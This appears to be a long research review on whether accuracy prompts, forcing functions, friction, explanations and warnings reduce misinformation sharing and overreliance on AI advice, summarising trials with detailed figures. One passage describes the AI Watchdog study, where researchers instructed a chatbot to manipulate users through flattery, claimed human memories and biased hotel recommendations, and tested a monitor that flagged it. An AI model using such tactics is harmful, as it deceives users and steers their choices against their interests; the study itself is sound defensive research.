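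*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two later preregistered trials, which found no effect from ad campaigns aimed at 967,640 users of Twitter (X). The campaigns tested an inoculation video about emotional manipulation, not an accuracy prompt, and the platform's imprecise ad targeting probably blurred the comparison. Measuring the same campaigns over 1, 6 or 24 hours could produce significant effects in opposite directions, which is more worrying for other field trials. The Facebook result depends on a one-hour window, and Lin and colleagues describe preregistrations for the Twitter experiments but none for the Facebook trial.

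### Prompts at the moment of action

An ad about accuracy may appear long before a user sees anything false, but Twitter has also tested a prompt that appears just as a user is about to send a reply she may regret. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe a six-week trial with 219,052 users. Two of the three researchers helped run the trial as Twitter employees. When a user in the treatment group tried to send a reply that Twitter's software classed as offensive, a screen showed her the text and let her edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The control group's replies went out as usual.

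Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over the six-week trial, the treatment group sent 5.80 offensive replies per person, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. Both groups sent about 200 replies per person in total, with no detectable difference, so the prompt did not simply put people off replying.

People revised or cancelled 31% of the prompted replies, but offensive replies fell by only 6.4%. One reason for the difference is that the prompt covered only about a third of offensive replies, partly because Twitter showed it to each user at most twice a day. A revised reply can also still be offensive.

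| Prompt | People analysed | Period | Relative effect | In absolute terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private message, Twitter | 5,379 | 24 hours | 4.8% higher average quality of news links | 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Accuracy ads, Facebook | 2.1 million recent sharers | 1 hour | 2.6% fewer people sharing misinformation | 2.13% of people instead of 2.19% |
| Accuracy ads, Twitter | 75,763 recent sharers | 8 to 22 days | 3.7% less low-quality content (6.3% among those who saw an ad) | About 4 to 6 fewer posts in every 100 |
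| Prompt to reconsider, Twitter | 219,052 | 6 weeks | 6.4% fewer offensive replies | 5.80 per person instead of 6.20 |

The biggest effect comes from a medical trial that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. It involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles who treated adults with respiratory infections for which antibiotics are inappropriate. The researchers randomly assigned the practices to one or more of three interventions, or to none, for 18 months. In "accountable justification", the electronic record system prompted clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic to write down why. In "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest inappropriate antibiotics. In "suggested alternatives", the system proposed other treatments.

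Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. It fell significantly further with justification and with peer comparison, but not with suggested alternatives. On average, these two interventions prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients, according to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017). The Facebook ads prevented one person in 1,750 from sharing.

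The contrast is partly because the problem arises less often on Facebook, where few users share misinformation in any given hour. But the justification prompt also had the advantage of appearing at the moment of decision and asking for a response, which the ads did not. Every group had been trained on the prescribing guidelines, so the clinicians knew enough to answer well. They may also have worried about who would read the justification, and the trial cannot separate the benefit of stopping to think from the benefit of feeling watched. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, found more consistent reductions from accountability and feedback than from digital tools alone, which suggests that being answerable matters.

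### Comparison with other nudges

Prompts to think are a kind of nudge, which tries to change behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without banning anything or altering the financial incentives. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) carried out the most comprehensive meta-analysis of nudges, with over 440 effect sizes from more than 200 studies. They concluded that nudges are effective and widely applicable, but also found moderate publication bias.

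Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data. They corrected for publication bias by averaging over several models of how journals might select which results to publish. After the correction, they found no remaining evidence that nudges work on average, though the interventions were very different and some could still work well. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' reading of the data.

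DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published academic trials of nudges with trials by "nudge units", organisations that put nudges into practice, often for governments. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, which cites these figures, notes that publication bias may explain much of the gap.

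Accuracy prompts have also had smaller effects outside the laboratory. They reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10% in experiments, but reduced actual sharing by between 2.6% and 6.3%. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pennycook and Rand included their unpublished experiments in the 10% figure. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect is smaller because many Facebook users scroll past an ad, while everyone in a survey sees the prompt. Rough labels for misinformation also add noise that can hide part of a real effect. People may also be poor at predicting what they would share.

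In the general literature, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found that making an option less convenient had an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for highlighting information. This hints that inconvenience is the stronger design, but the ranking is shaky because the first estimate rests on five results and could plausibly be anything from 0.14 to 1.19. An AI interface that simply made advice tiresome to accept could also have the same drawback as a stern warning, reducing overreliance but increasing underreliance.

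### From the first headline to the end of the session

In the Cambridge replication, the benefit seemed to fade within a single survey, after the first few headlines. Van der Linden and Roozenbeek estimate that most people would get through those headlines in no more than a few seconds. They compare this with other priming effects, in which brief exposure to an idea influences what people do next. Those effects also tend to vanish quickly.

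Pennycook and Rand also tested whether the effect fades over successive headlines, using the eight of their experiments that had recorded headline order. The 10,236 participants each saw 20 to 30 headlines. The prompt raised discernment by 0.065 on the first four headlines and by 0.045 on the rest. The overall downward trend narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062), and there was no sign of a trend after the fourth headline (p = 0.77).

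So the effect may lose about a third of its size almost at once and then hold steady until the end of the session. This is better evidence than the Cambridge analysis, which was exploratory and looked for a change in an effect that was already very small. But survey participants go straight from the prompt to the headlines, and the session ends within minutes. Neither analysis shows what happens when someone sees a prompt, then watches a few videos and talks with family before a false story appears.

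### Hours and days

The Twitter message experiment found an effect over 24 hours, but the researchers didn't know when, or whether, each person read the message, so the benefit might have lasted all day or been concentrated in the minutes after reading. The researchers measured nothing beyond the first day.

The Facebook trial is more informative. Recent sharers posted 2.9% fewer pieces of misinformation in the hour after a prompt. Over the full three weeks they posted 0.2% fewer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% fewer to 0.1% more). The trial rules out an effect that lasted a week after each ad, because the three-week figure would then have been much closer to 2.9%. It does not rule out an effect that lasted a day. With 3.2 ads in 21 days, exactly one day at full strength after each ad would have reduced the total by roughly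 0.4%, which is just inside the interval. The data fit an effect that lasts somewhere between an hour and a day.

In the Twitter ad campaigns, by contrast, the effect showed no sign of shrinking from the first day to the last (p = 0.98). Users saw new prompts every day, so this result does not show how long the effect of a single prompt lasts. It suggests that an effect can continue for as long as the prompts do, at least over one to three weeks and when the prompts vary. The team rotated 50 videos so that people would not learn to ignore them. People may not keep responding to one identical prompt, and Katsaros and colleagues found that users became more likely to send their replies unchanged with each further warning. Lin and colleagues did not analyse what users shared after the ads stopped, although they had registered a plan to do so for the Canadian experiment.

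A short-lived effect is a bigger problem for a social network than for an AI interface. Facebook can't predict when a user will next see a false story, so the effect of a prompt has to last until then. A diagnostic program can show a prompt each time it is about to give advice.

### After the prompts stop

Some organisations might hope to prompt people for a while and then stop, once thinking has become a habit. The antibiotics trial is the best test of that hope. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the same clinicians for 12 months after the interventions ended, over 7,489 visits. CIDRAP gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing:

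| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later | Gap to the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points, then 3.0 |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points, then 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points, then 5.5 |

The justification group's advantage over the control group shrank by about 80% in a year. Roughly two-thirds of that was because its clinicians began prescribing more again, and the rest was because the control group kept improving. After a year, only the peer comparison group still did significantly better than the control group. Some clinicians received more than one intervention, so these raw gaps don't isolate the effect of each. Linder and colleagues adjusted for this in their statistical tests. The clinicians were volunteers from selected clinics and may have been more eager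 to improve than most.

Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from their screens, while the monthly comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. An antibiotics specialist not involved in the study told CIDRAP that doctors are competitive and that "public shaming works".

Even the effect of peer comparison fades. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits at 29 practices that had combined peer comparison with an educational session. The prescribing rate was 35.2% before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so about half of the improvement was lost. The study compared time periods, so other changes over those years could account for some of the difference.

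The justification prompt worked for the 18 months it was switched on, much longer than any of the social media trials lasted. Removing it undid most of the gain, even among trained professionals who had practised the better behaviour all that time. A hospital or law firm that adopts a similar prompt for AI advice should therefore expect to keep it running, and to spend time on it at every decision.

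## Does making people think before they accept an AI's answer reduce overreliance?

Making people think before they accept an AI's answer has reduced overreliance in some experiments, but there is little evidence that it makes their decisions more accurate overall. Most of the experiments had a few hundred participants or fewer, and nearly every one tested a different design. There is no long series of similar tests, as there is for accuracy prompts.

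### Would an accuracy prompt work on AI advice?

According to the inattention account, an accuracy prompt works by reminding people of a goal they forgot while scrolling. But someone who asks an AI to check a contract or identify a rash usually wants a correct answer already. In Pennycook and Rand's limited-attention model, that person is already paying full attention to accuracy before the prompt appears, so the prompt can't increase it.

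A user may also lack the knowledge to act on a reminder, as the low $d'$ in Berger and colleagues' data suggested ($d'$ measures how well people distinguish correct from incorrect information). Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 people followed a chatbot's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Those averages give a $d'$ of about 0.6, compared with at least 1.5 for people judging headlines. We can't tell from them whether participants checked for errors and missed them or didn't check.

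Sharing a dubious headline also conflicts with the goal of being accurate, whereas following an AI can seem like the best way to achieve it. A user who believes the AI knows more than she does might respond to a reminder about accuracy by trusting it more. *Raising the Stakes* hints at this, as participants in the high-stakes group tended to resist wrong advice less often than those in the low-stakes group, although the difference was not significant. In both groups, people who took longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. That looks more like a change in $c$, the general tendency to accept or reject advice, than an improvement in $d'$.

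People who use AI don't always try as hard as they could to be accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer when they had access to an AI that was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants consulted and followed the AI less often and got more answers right. The money should have made little difference if they had already been trying their hardest. But paid participants still said "I don't know" far less often than people without the AI, so extra motivation solved only part of the problem. A reminder to think about accuracy is also weaker than payment, which makes people care more about it.

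Nobody appears to have published a test of a plain accuracy prompt on people taking AI advice. The closest is probably *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which 400 people answered questions, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, and others saw it altered in another way. These changes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A disclaimer also warns users that the AI may be wrong, while an accuracy prompt gives no information about the content. The earlier tests listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) include expressions of uncertainty, links to sources and descriptions of where an AI tends to fail, which also give users information. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Intervention Effect of Accuracy Prompt on Misinformation Sharing*, studied accuracy prompts with GPT,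 but apparently to see how the prompts affect the model's own handling of misinformation.

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by asking half of the participants to judge the accuracy of one unrelated AI answer, then giving everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice. Until someone does, the case for using reflection interventions with AI advice depends on designs that require more of the user.

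### The experiment with meal images

The best-known test of such designs is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed 199 participants' answers. Participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten.

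The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. On the other meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing an ingredient that was low in them. A participant who looked carefully at the picture might therefore have noticed that the AI had overlooked, say, the rice.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others used one of two ordinary designs, which showed its suggestion immediately, along with estimates of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of these designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

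- They chose their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Each person answered 12 scored questions with one design and 12 with another, and the AI was wrong on three in each set. The results for the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
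|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant accepted its advice | | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant made a different mistake | | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: participant answered correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All cases: participant answered correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of correct answers. Both differences were clearly significant. But people who had never seen the AI's advice got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing designs restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting 30 seconds.

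The results were weaker for the complete decision, which required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI's advice was wrong, correct decisions rose from 3% to 9%. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant.

### The hidden loss on right advice

Over all cases, participants chose the right ingredient to remove 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs. Since the forcing designs clearly helped when the AI was wrong, they probably did some harm when it was right. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy on right advice separately, but their other figures imply it. Let $r$ be the share of correct answers when the AI was right, which was three-quarters of the time. For the ordinary designs,

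$$0.75\,r + 0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.56, \qquad \text{so } r \approx 0.72$$

and for the forcing designs,

$$0.75\,r + 0.25 \times 0.27 = 0.57, \qquad \text{so } r \approx 0.67$$

In 100 cases, people using the forcing designs therefore gave about five more correct answers when the AI was wrong and about four fewer when it was right. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages, which the researchers had adjusted for differences between participants, and each overall average has a standard error of two percentage points. The true loss could be zero or twice as large. Some loss is still the simplest explanation for why overall accuracy barely changed even though people did much better when the AI was wrong.

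The forcing designs look better when the same figures are put into the signal detection formulas. Participants' $d'$ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so they seem to have become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. Their $c$ moved from about −0.5 to −0.2, so they also seem to have become more reluctant to accept any advice. The data are too imprecise to be sure that $d'$ improved. But if the improvement is real, the forcing designs did more than a stern warning would, and much of the benefit was lost because participants also became more suspicious of an AI that was usually right.

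If the same gain and loss applied to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, making people think first would lower accuracy by about four percentage points, though people might behave differently with a better AI. Even with the ordinary designs, participants rejected a lot of good advice. Someone who always accepted the AI's suggestion would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, far more often than the average participant did with any design.

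### Who liked it and who benefited

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but this trade-off seems fairly mild in the average ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 with the ordinary designs and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that participants who trusted and liked the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. That could be because noticing the AI's mistakes made them like it less.

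Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition came from dividing the participants into two halves by their scores. For the complete decision on wrong advice, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% correct, while low scorers' improvement from 3% to 6% was not significant. On the ingredient to remove, however, the two halves gained almost equally:

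| When the AI was wrong | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers: correct ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Low scorers: correct ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| High scorers: accepted wrong advice | 77% | 57% |
| Low scorers: accepted wrong advice | 50% | 37% |

This experiment offers little support for the reasonable worry that forcing people to think first gives the least help to those who overrely most. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that the halves differ. Low scorers also didn't overrely more in this experiment. They accepted wrong advice less often, mainly because they made more mistakes of their own.

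The two groups differed more clearly in their ratings. People who scored high on enjoying thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. This complicates making the feature optional, because the high scorers might be the first to switch it off.

### Answering first

Asking users for their own answer first is appealing because it gives them something to compare with the AI's. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested a related idea in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which was whether practising a task alone first would protect people from an AI's errors. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. They had learned a simple rule, for example that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive.

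The simulated AI was right except on samples with a 40/60 mix of dark and light cells, which it always put in the wrong category. In the third experiment, which had 197 participants, one group classified 40 samples alone and then 40 with the AI. The other group did the same in the reverse order. The error rates on the 40/60 samples were:

| Group | First 40 samples | Second 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
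| Alone first, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Practising first without the AI didn't visibly protect people from its errors. People who had just classified these samples almost perfectly made as many errors with the AI as people who had relied on it from the start. Yet 81% of all participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

This result complicates the argument that AI users lack the knowledge to act on a reminder. These participants knew how to classify the samples but stopped applying that knowledge once a label appeared above the picture. In that respect they were like people who share headlines they could have recognised as false, and a well-timed reminder might have helped them.

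During the AI phase of the experiment, participants saw each sample and the AI's label together, so the experiment did not test a strict answer-first design, in which people commit to their own answer before seeing the advice. Committing first might work better than earlier practice, but it apparently did not always stop people from following wrong advice in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. People without the AI got 49% of the relevant questions right, so many participants who answered first must have initially chosen the correct ingredient. If they scored close to the 27% average for the forcing designs, a good number of them then switched to the AI's wrong suggestion.

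The other half of Vicente and Matute's results provides a better argument for answering first. People who began with the AI kept making its characteristic mistake after it was removed. Their error rate was 33%, compared with 7% for people who had not yet seen its advice. Once people have seen an AI's answers, their judgment may no longer be independent of it. An organisation that wants two separate opinions should therefore collect the human one first, even if some people later change it.

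Other tests of forcing functions have also had disappointing results. For example, *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tests defences against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric decisions.

### Questions about an AI's plan

AI systems now often write a plan before they carry out a long task, and the user can approve or correct it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people find errors. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

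After giving a first opinion of the draft, one group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it, from a list or in their own words. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers counted participants as overreliant if they accepted a draft that contained an error.

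Overreliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the "what if" group, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Doing both exercises brought no significant benefit over doing one, although participants rated the combination as the most helpful. The researchers suggest that several questions in a row may divide people's attention too much. The assumptions exercise did not measurably increase overall mental workload.

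The paper concludes that asking about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but neither exercise differed significantly from clicking "Proceed". The experiment therefore gives some support for choosing one question over the other, but it doesn't show that asking either is better than asking none. With only 45 to 60 people in each group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

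An appendix seems to contradict even the favourable ranking. It estimates how often people judged the drafts correctly after adjusting for personality, experience with AI and the difficulty of each task. The assumptions group comes out worst, at 33%, compared with 52% for the group that clicked "Proceed". Wrong answers were probably recorded as correct, because the appendix reverses two patterns in the raw results. It ranks all four groups in exactly the opposite order, and it makes the drafts with deliberate errors look easier to judge than the clean ones. If so, the 33% and 52% are error rates, and the appendix supports the main finding. But Ghosh and colleagues don't explain the conflict, so the result needs a correction or a replication before anyone relies on it.

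Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions exercise might work. One participant had skimmed a draft plan and wasn't sure where to start checking it. When she had to name an assumption, she went back to the plan and saw that one step relied on information the AI had never received. This kind of question gives users a way to find errors, while accuracy prompts only remind them to be careful.

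Other reflective questions have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people used AI advice before and after the researchers added aids to the interface. Asking people to rate their confidence did not significantly improve how they relied on the AI, and people who answered reflective questions still tended to follow it when it was wrong. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which Li and colleagues combined explanations with guided reflection. Overreliance fell and decisions became more accurate.

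### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Designers have many more ways to slow people down with a chatbot than with a single recommendation. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six of these ways and asked 24 people to try each one. Participants wrote paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI, and rated how strongly they felt each text was their own, from 1 to 5.

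| Condition | What the user had to do | Sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Nothing extra | 2.0 |
| Hold to reveal | Hold down four keys at once to see the reply | 3.0 |
| Answer first | Draft a reply before seeing the chatbot's | 3.0 |
| Timer | Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| One sentence | Work with one-sentence replies | 3.4 |
| Long prompt | Write at least 20 words to get a reply half as long | 3.9 |
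| Questions only | Work with a chatbot that replied only with questions | 4.3 |
| No AI | Write alone | 4.7 |

All six frictions significantly increased people's workload, time spent and sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot that replied only with questions also helped people remember what they had written. Drafting an answer first was the least frustrating of the six, but it did not improve memory.

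The extra time is hard to justify. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and up to twice as long with friction. One participant objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". On average, each of the six designs took longer than writing without AI, so people who want to feel that a text is their own, and don't mind the effort, could write it themselves.

Some participants also got around the rules without doing the extra thinking. One met the minimum prompt length by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. It is much harder for a program to check that a user has thought about her words than that she has typed 20 of them.

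Chen and Gero's experiment included no wrong advice, so it cannot show whether friction reduces overreliance. A stronger sense of ownership might make people check a text more carefully, since the mistakes would feel like their own. It might also make them more confident in the AI's errors.

### A chatbot that won't give the answer

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", ran a much larger trial of a chatbot that asks questions. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses the answers of 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to scenarios designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no chatbot, and another could consult one if they wished. Two more groups had to send a chatbot at least one message before answering. One of these groups used a chatbot that gave advice in the normal way, while the other used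 one instructed to help people think through the problem without giving them the answer.

In the sunk-cost scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Half had already paid a $300 fee for the hotel, and half had paid $30. Neither group could get the money back, so the amount shouldn't affect their choice of room. Without the chatbot, people who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel.

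In the outcome bias scenario, a taxi driver took the route that was usually more reliable, but it made the passenger miss a flight. In the decoy scenario, a poor-value magazine subscription made an expensive one look like a bargain. The table shows the size of each bias in percentage points, calculated from BIT's regression results. Smaller numbers mean less bias.

| Bias | No chatbot | Chatbot that gave advice | Reflective chatbot |
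|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The chatbot that gave advice significantly reduced the first two biases. It also reduced the fourth, the tendency for a random number to influence people's estimates, by more than 90%. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce any of the four. It made answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, but that is an improvement only if the two cases are alike.

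Most of the scenarios did not involve wrong advice, so the trial was not a test of overreliance. In the decoy scenario, which comes closest, the ordinary chatbot sometimes identified the decoy as a marketing trick but still recommended the expensive subscription, and the bias tripled. The reflective chatbot appears to have done less damage. However, a chatbot that refuses to give an answer withholds good advice as well as bad, and most of the advice in this trial was good.

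Practice with the reflective chatbot also had no detectable effect on what people did without it. After removing the chatbots, BIT gave everyone two new scenarios, about sunk costs and decoys, and found no significant differences between the groups.

All these comparisons are uncertain because many people quit the survey. In the group with no chatbot, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had the reflective one. Most of the extra dropout therefore came from having to use any chatbot, which included waiting up to ten seconds for each reply. The people who stayed were probably more patient than those who left, and BIT warns that some of its results could shrink or reverse under the worst assumptions about those who quit.

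## Do warnings, explanations and signs of doubt work better than forced thinking?

Giving users helpful information has worked at least as well as making them think harder in the few experiments that compare the two directly, and it has usually taken less time. But the information has to make wrong answers easier to spot, and many explanations and warnings don't do that.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

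By the early 2020s, experiments had repeatedly failed to show that explanations reduce overreliance. Forcing functions, such as those in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, seemed necessary to make people engage with an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in these experiments hadn't saved people any work.

In rough terms, their cost-benefit argument implies that a user checks an answer when

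$$p \times q \times B > C$$

Here $p$ is how likely she thinks it is that the AI is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $B$ is what she would gain by avoiding it, and $C$ is the effort of checking. Suppose she thinks the AI is wrong one time in ten, a check would catch half of its errors, and avoiding an error is worth $20 to her. Checking is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $20 = $1, so she will skip any check that feels like more than a dollar's worth of effort. A good explanation can raise $q$ or lower $C$. A believable warning about this answer raises $p$, and at one half, checking is worth $5.

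In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. (The sizes they give for each experiment add up to more than 731, perhaps because some experiments shared participants.) In the first experiment, explanations made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes, which matched the earlier failures. On harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer.

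In the second and third experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. In the fourth, overreliance fell as the payment for a correct answer rose. Participants in the fifth placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was hard and when the explanation was easy to understand.

Mazes suit this approach unusually well because checking the explanation is much easier than solving the maze. The same is true of few diagnoses or legal opinions. The experiments show that explanations can work, but a designer can't assume that a particular explanation will.

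*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether partial explanations could both inform people and make them think. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

Partial explanations, which leave something out to provoke thought, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition gained more from the explanations, so the worry that forcing functions mostly help people who already like thinking applies to explanations too.

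### A warning with and without a written reply

*AI Watchdog*, an August 2026 experiment by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and KASIKORN Labs, is the most direct comparison of a warning with forced thinking. Each of the 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate the user at ten points in these conversations. It might flatter her, claim to have human memories, introduce a topic she hadn't raised, encourage something unwise or favour one brand over another. For example, it called one hotel "a boutique gem" and gave a rival hotel one plain sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had worse ratings. After each manipulative message, participants decided whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

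A separate program monitored the conversation and appeared on the screen as a cartoon dog. When it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected tactic and showed a question about the message. Some participants could dismiss this warning and carry on, while others had to type a reply first. Two more groups saw no warnings but read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one also had to write an example of a manipulative message. A control group had no help.

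| Condition | Manipulative suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Same warning, with a required written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning did significantly better than no help (p = 0.004). With it, 13% of participants chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% in the control group. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best, but it had no detectable benefit over no help (p = 0.15) or the dismissible warning (p = 0.19).

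Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could not reliably detect small effects. Given how much participants varied, requiring a reply could have made the warning anywhere from about 1 percentage point better to 19 points worse. The requirement may have done no harm, but it is unlikely to have helped much.

The researchers suggest that a brief warning can change behaviour without taking much attention, whereas writing a reply takes attention that people need to examine the message. They did not measure attention or mental effort, so this explanation is untested. The number of warnings could also have mattered. The detection program gave about 13 warnings in 28 messages, about four of them for messages the researchers had intended to be harmless. Participants who had to reply to every warning may have tired of it or started typing anything that let them continue.

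The researchers' preregistered main measure was how often participants flagged a manipulative message by clicking on an icon. None of the designs increased flagging, and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The lower compliance is therefore a secondary result, although it remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants may have resisted manipulation without flagging it because someone who has just seen the dog bark has little reason to report the same message herself.

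Following a manipulative suggestion also isn't always overreliance. The worse hotel was clearly a bad choice, but a chatbot can flatter someone and then make a good suggestion. The paper doesn't compare the groups' choices after harmless messages, so some of the 18-point fall could be underreliance.

### Disclaimers and signs of doubt

*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, measured both kinds of error. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They gave each answer once before seeing advice from GPT-4o and again afterwards. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

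The control group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words in red or pink if the model had given them a low probability when it wrote the text. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so participants had to work out what the AI was recommending.

The table includes only cases in which the AI's advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's number counts as following the advice, and advice counts as good if following it would have improved the estimate.

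| | Logic: overreliance | Logic: underreliance | Jars: overreliance | Jars: underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Final answer left out | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |

On the logic questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced overreliance. They also seemed to increase underreliance, though not significantly. In signal detection terms, highlighting barely changed people's ability to tell right advice from wrong ($d'$ went from about 0.3 to 0.4). It mostly made them more reluctant to accept any advice ($c$ went from about −0.3 to 0.1). Highlighting also made people rate the AI as less accurate and less helpful.

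The disclaimer was the only design that did better on both kinds of error, with a $d'$ of about 0.7, and it took hardly any extra time. But the evidence is weak. Its improvement in appropriate reliance was only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers ran 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the benefit did not appear with the jars. None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

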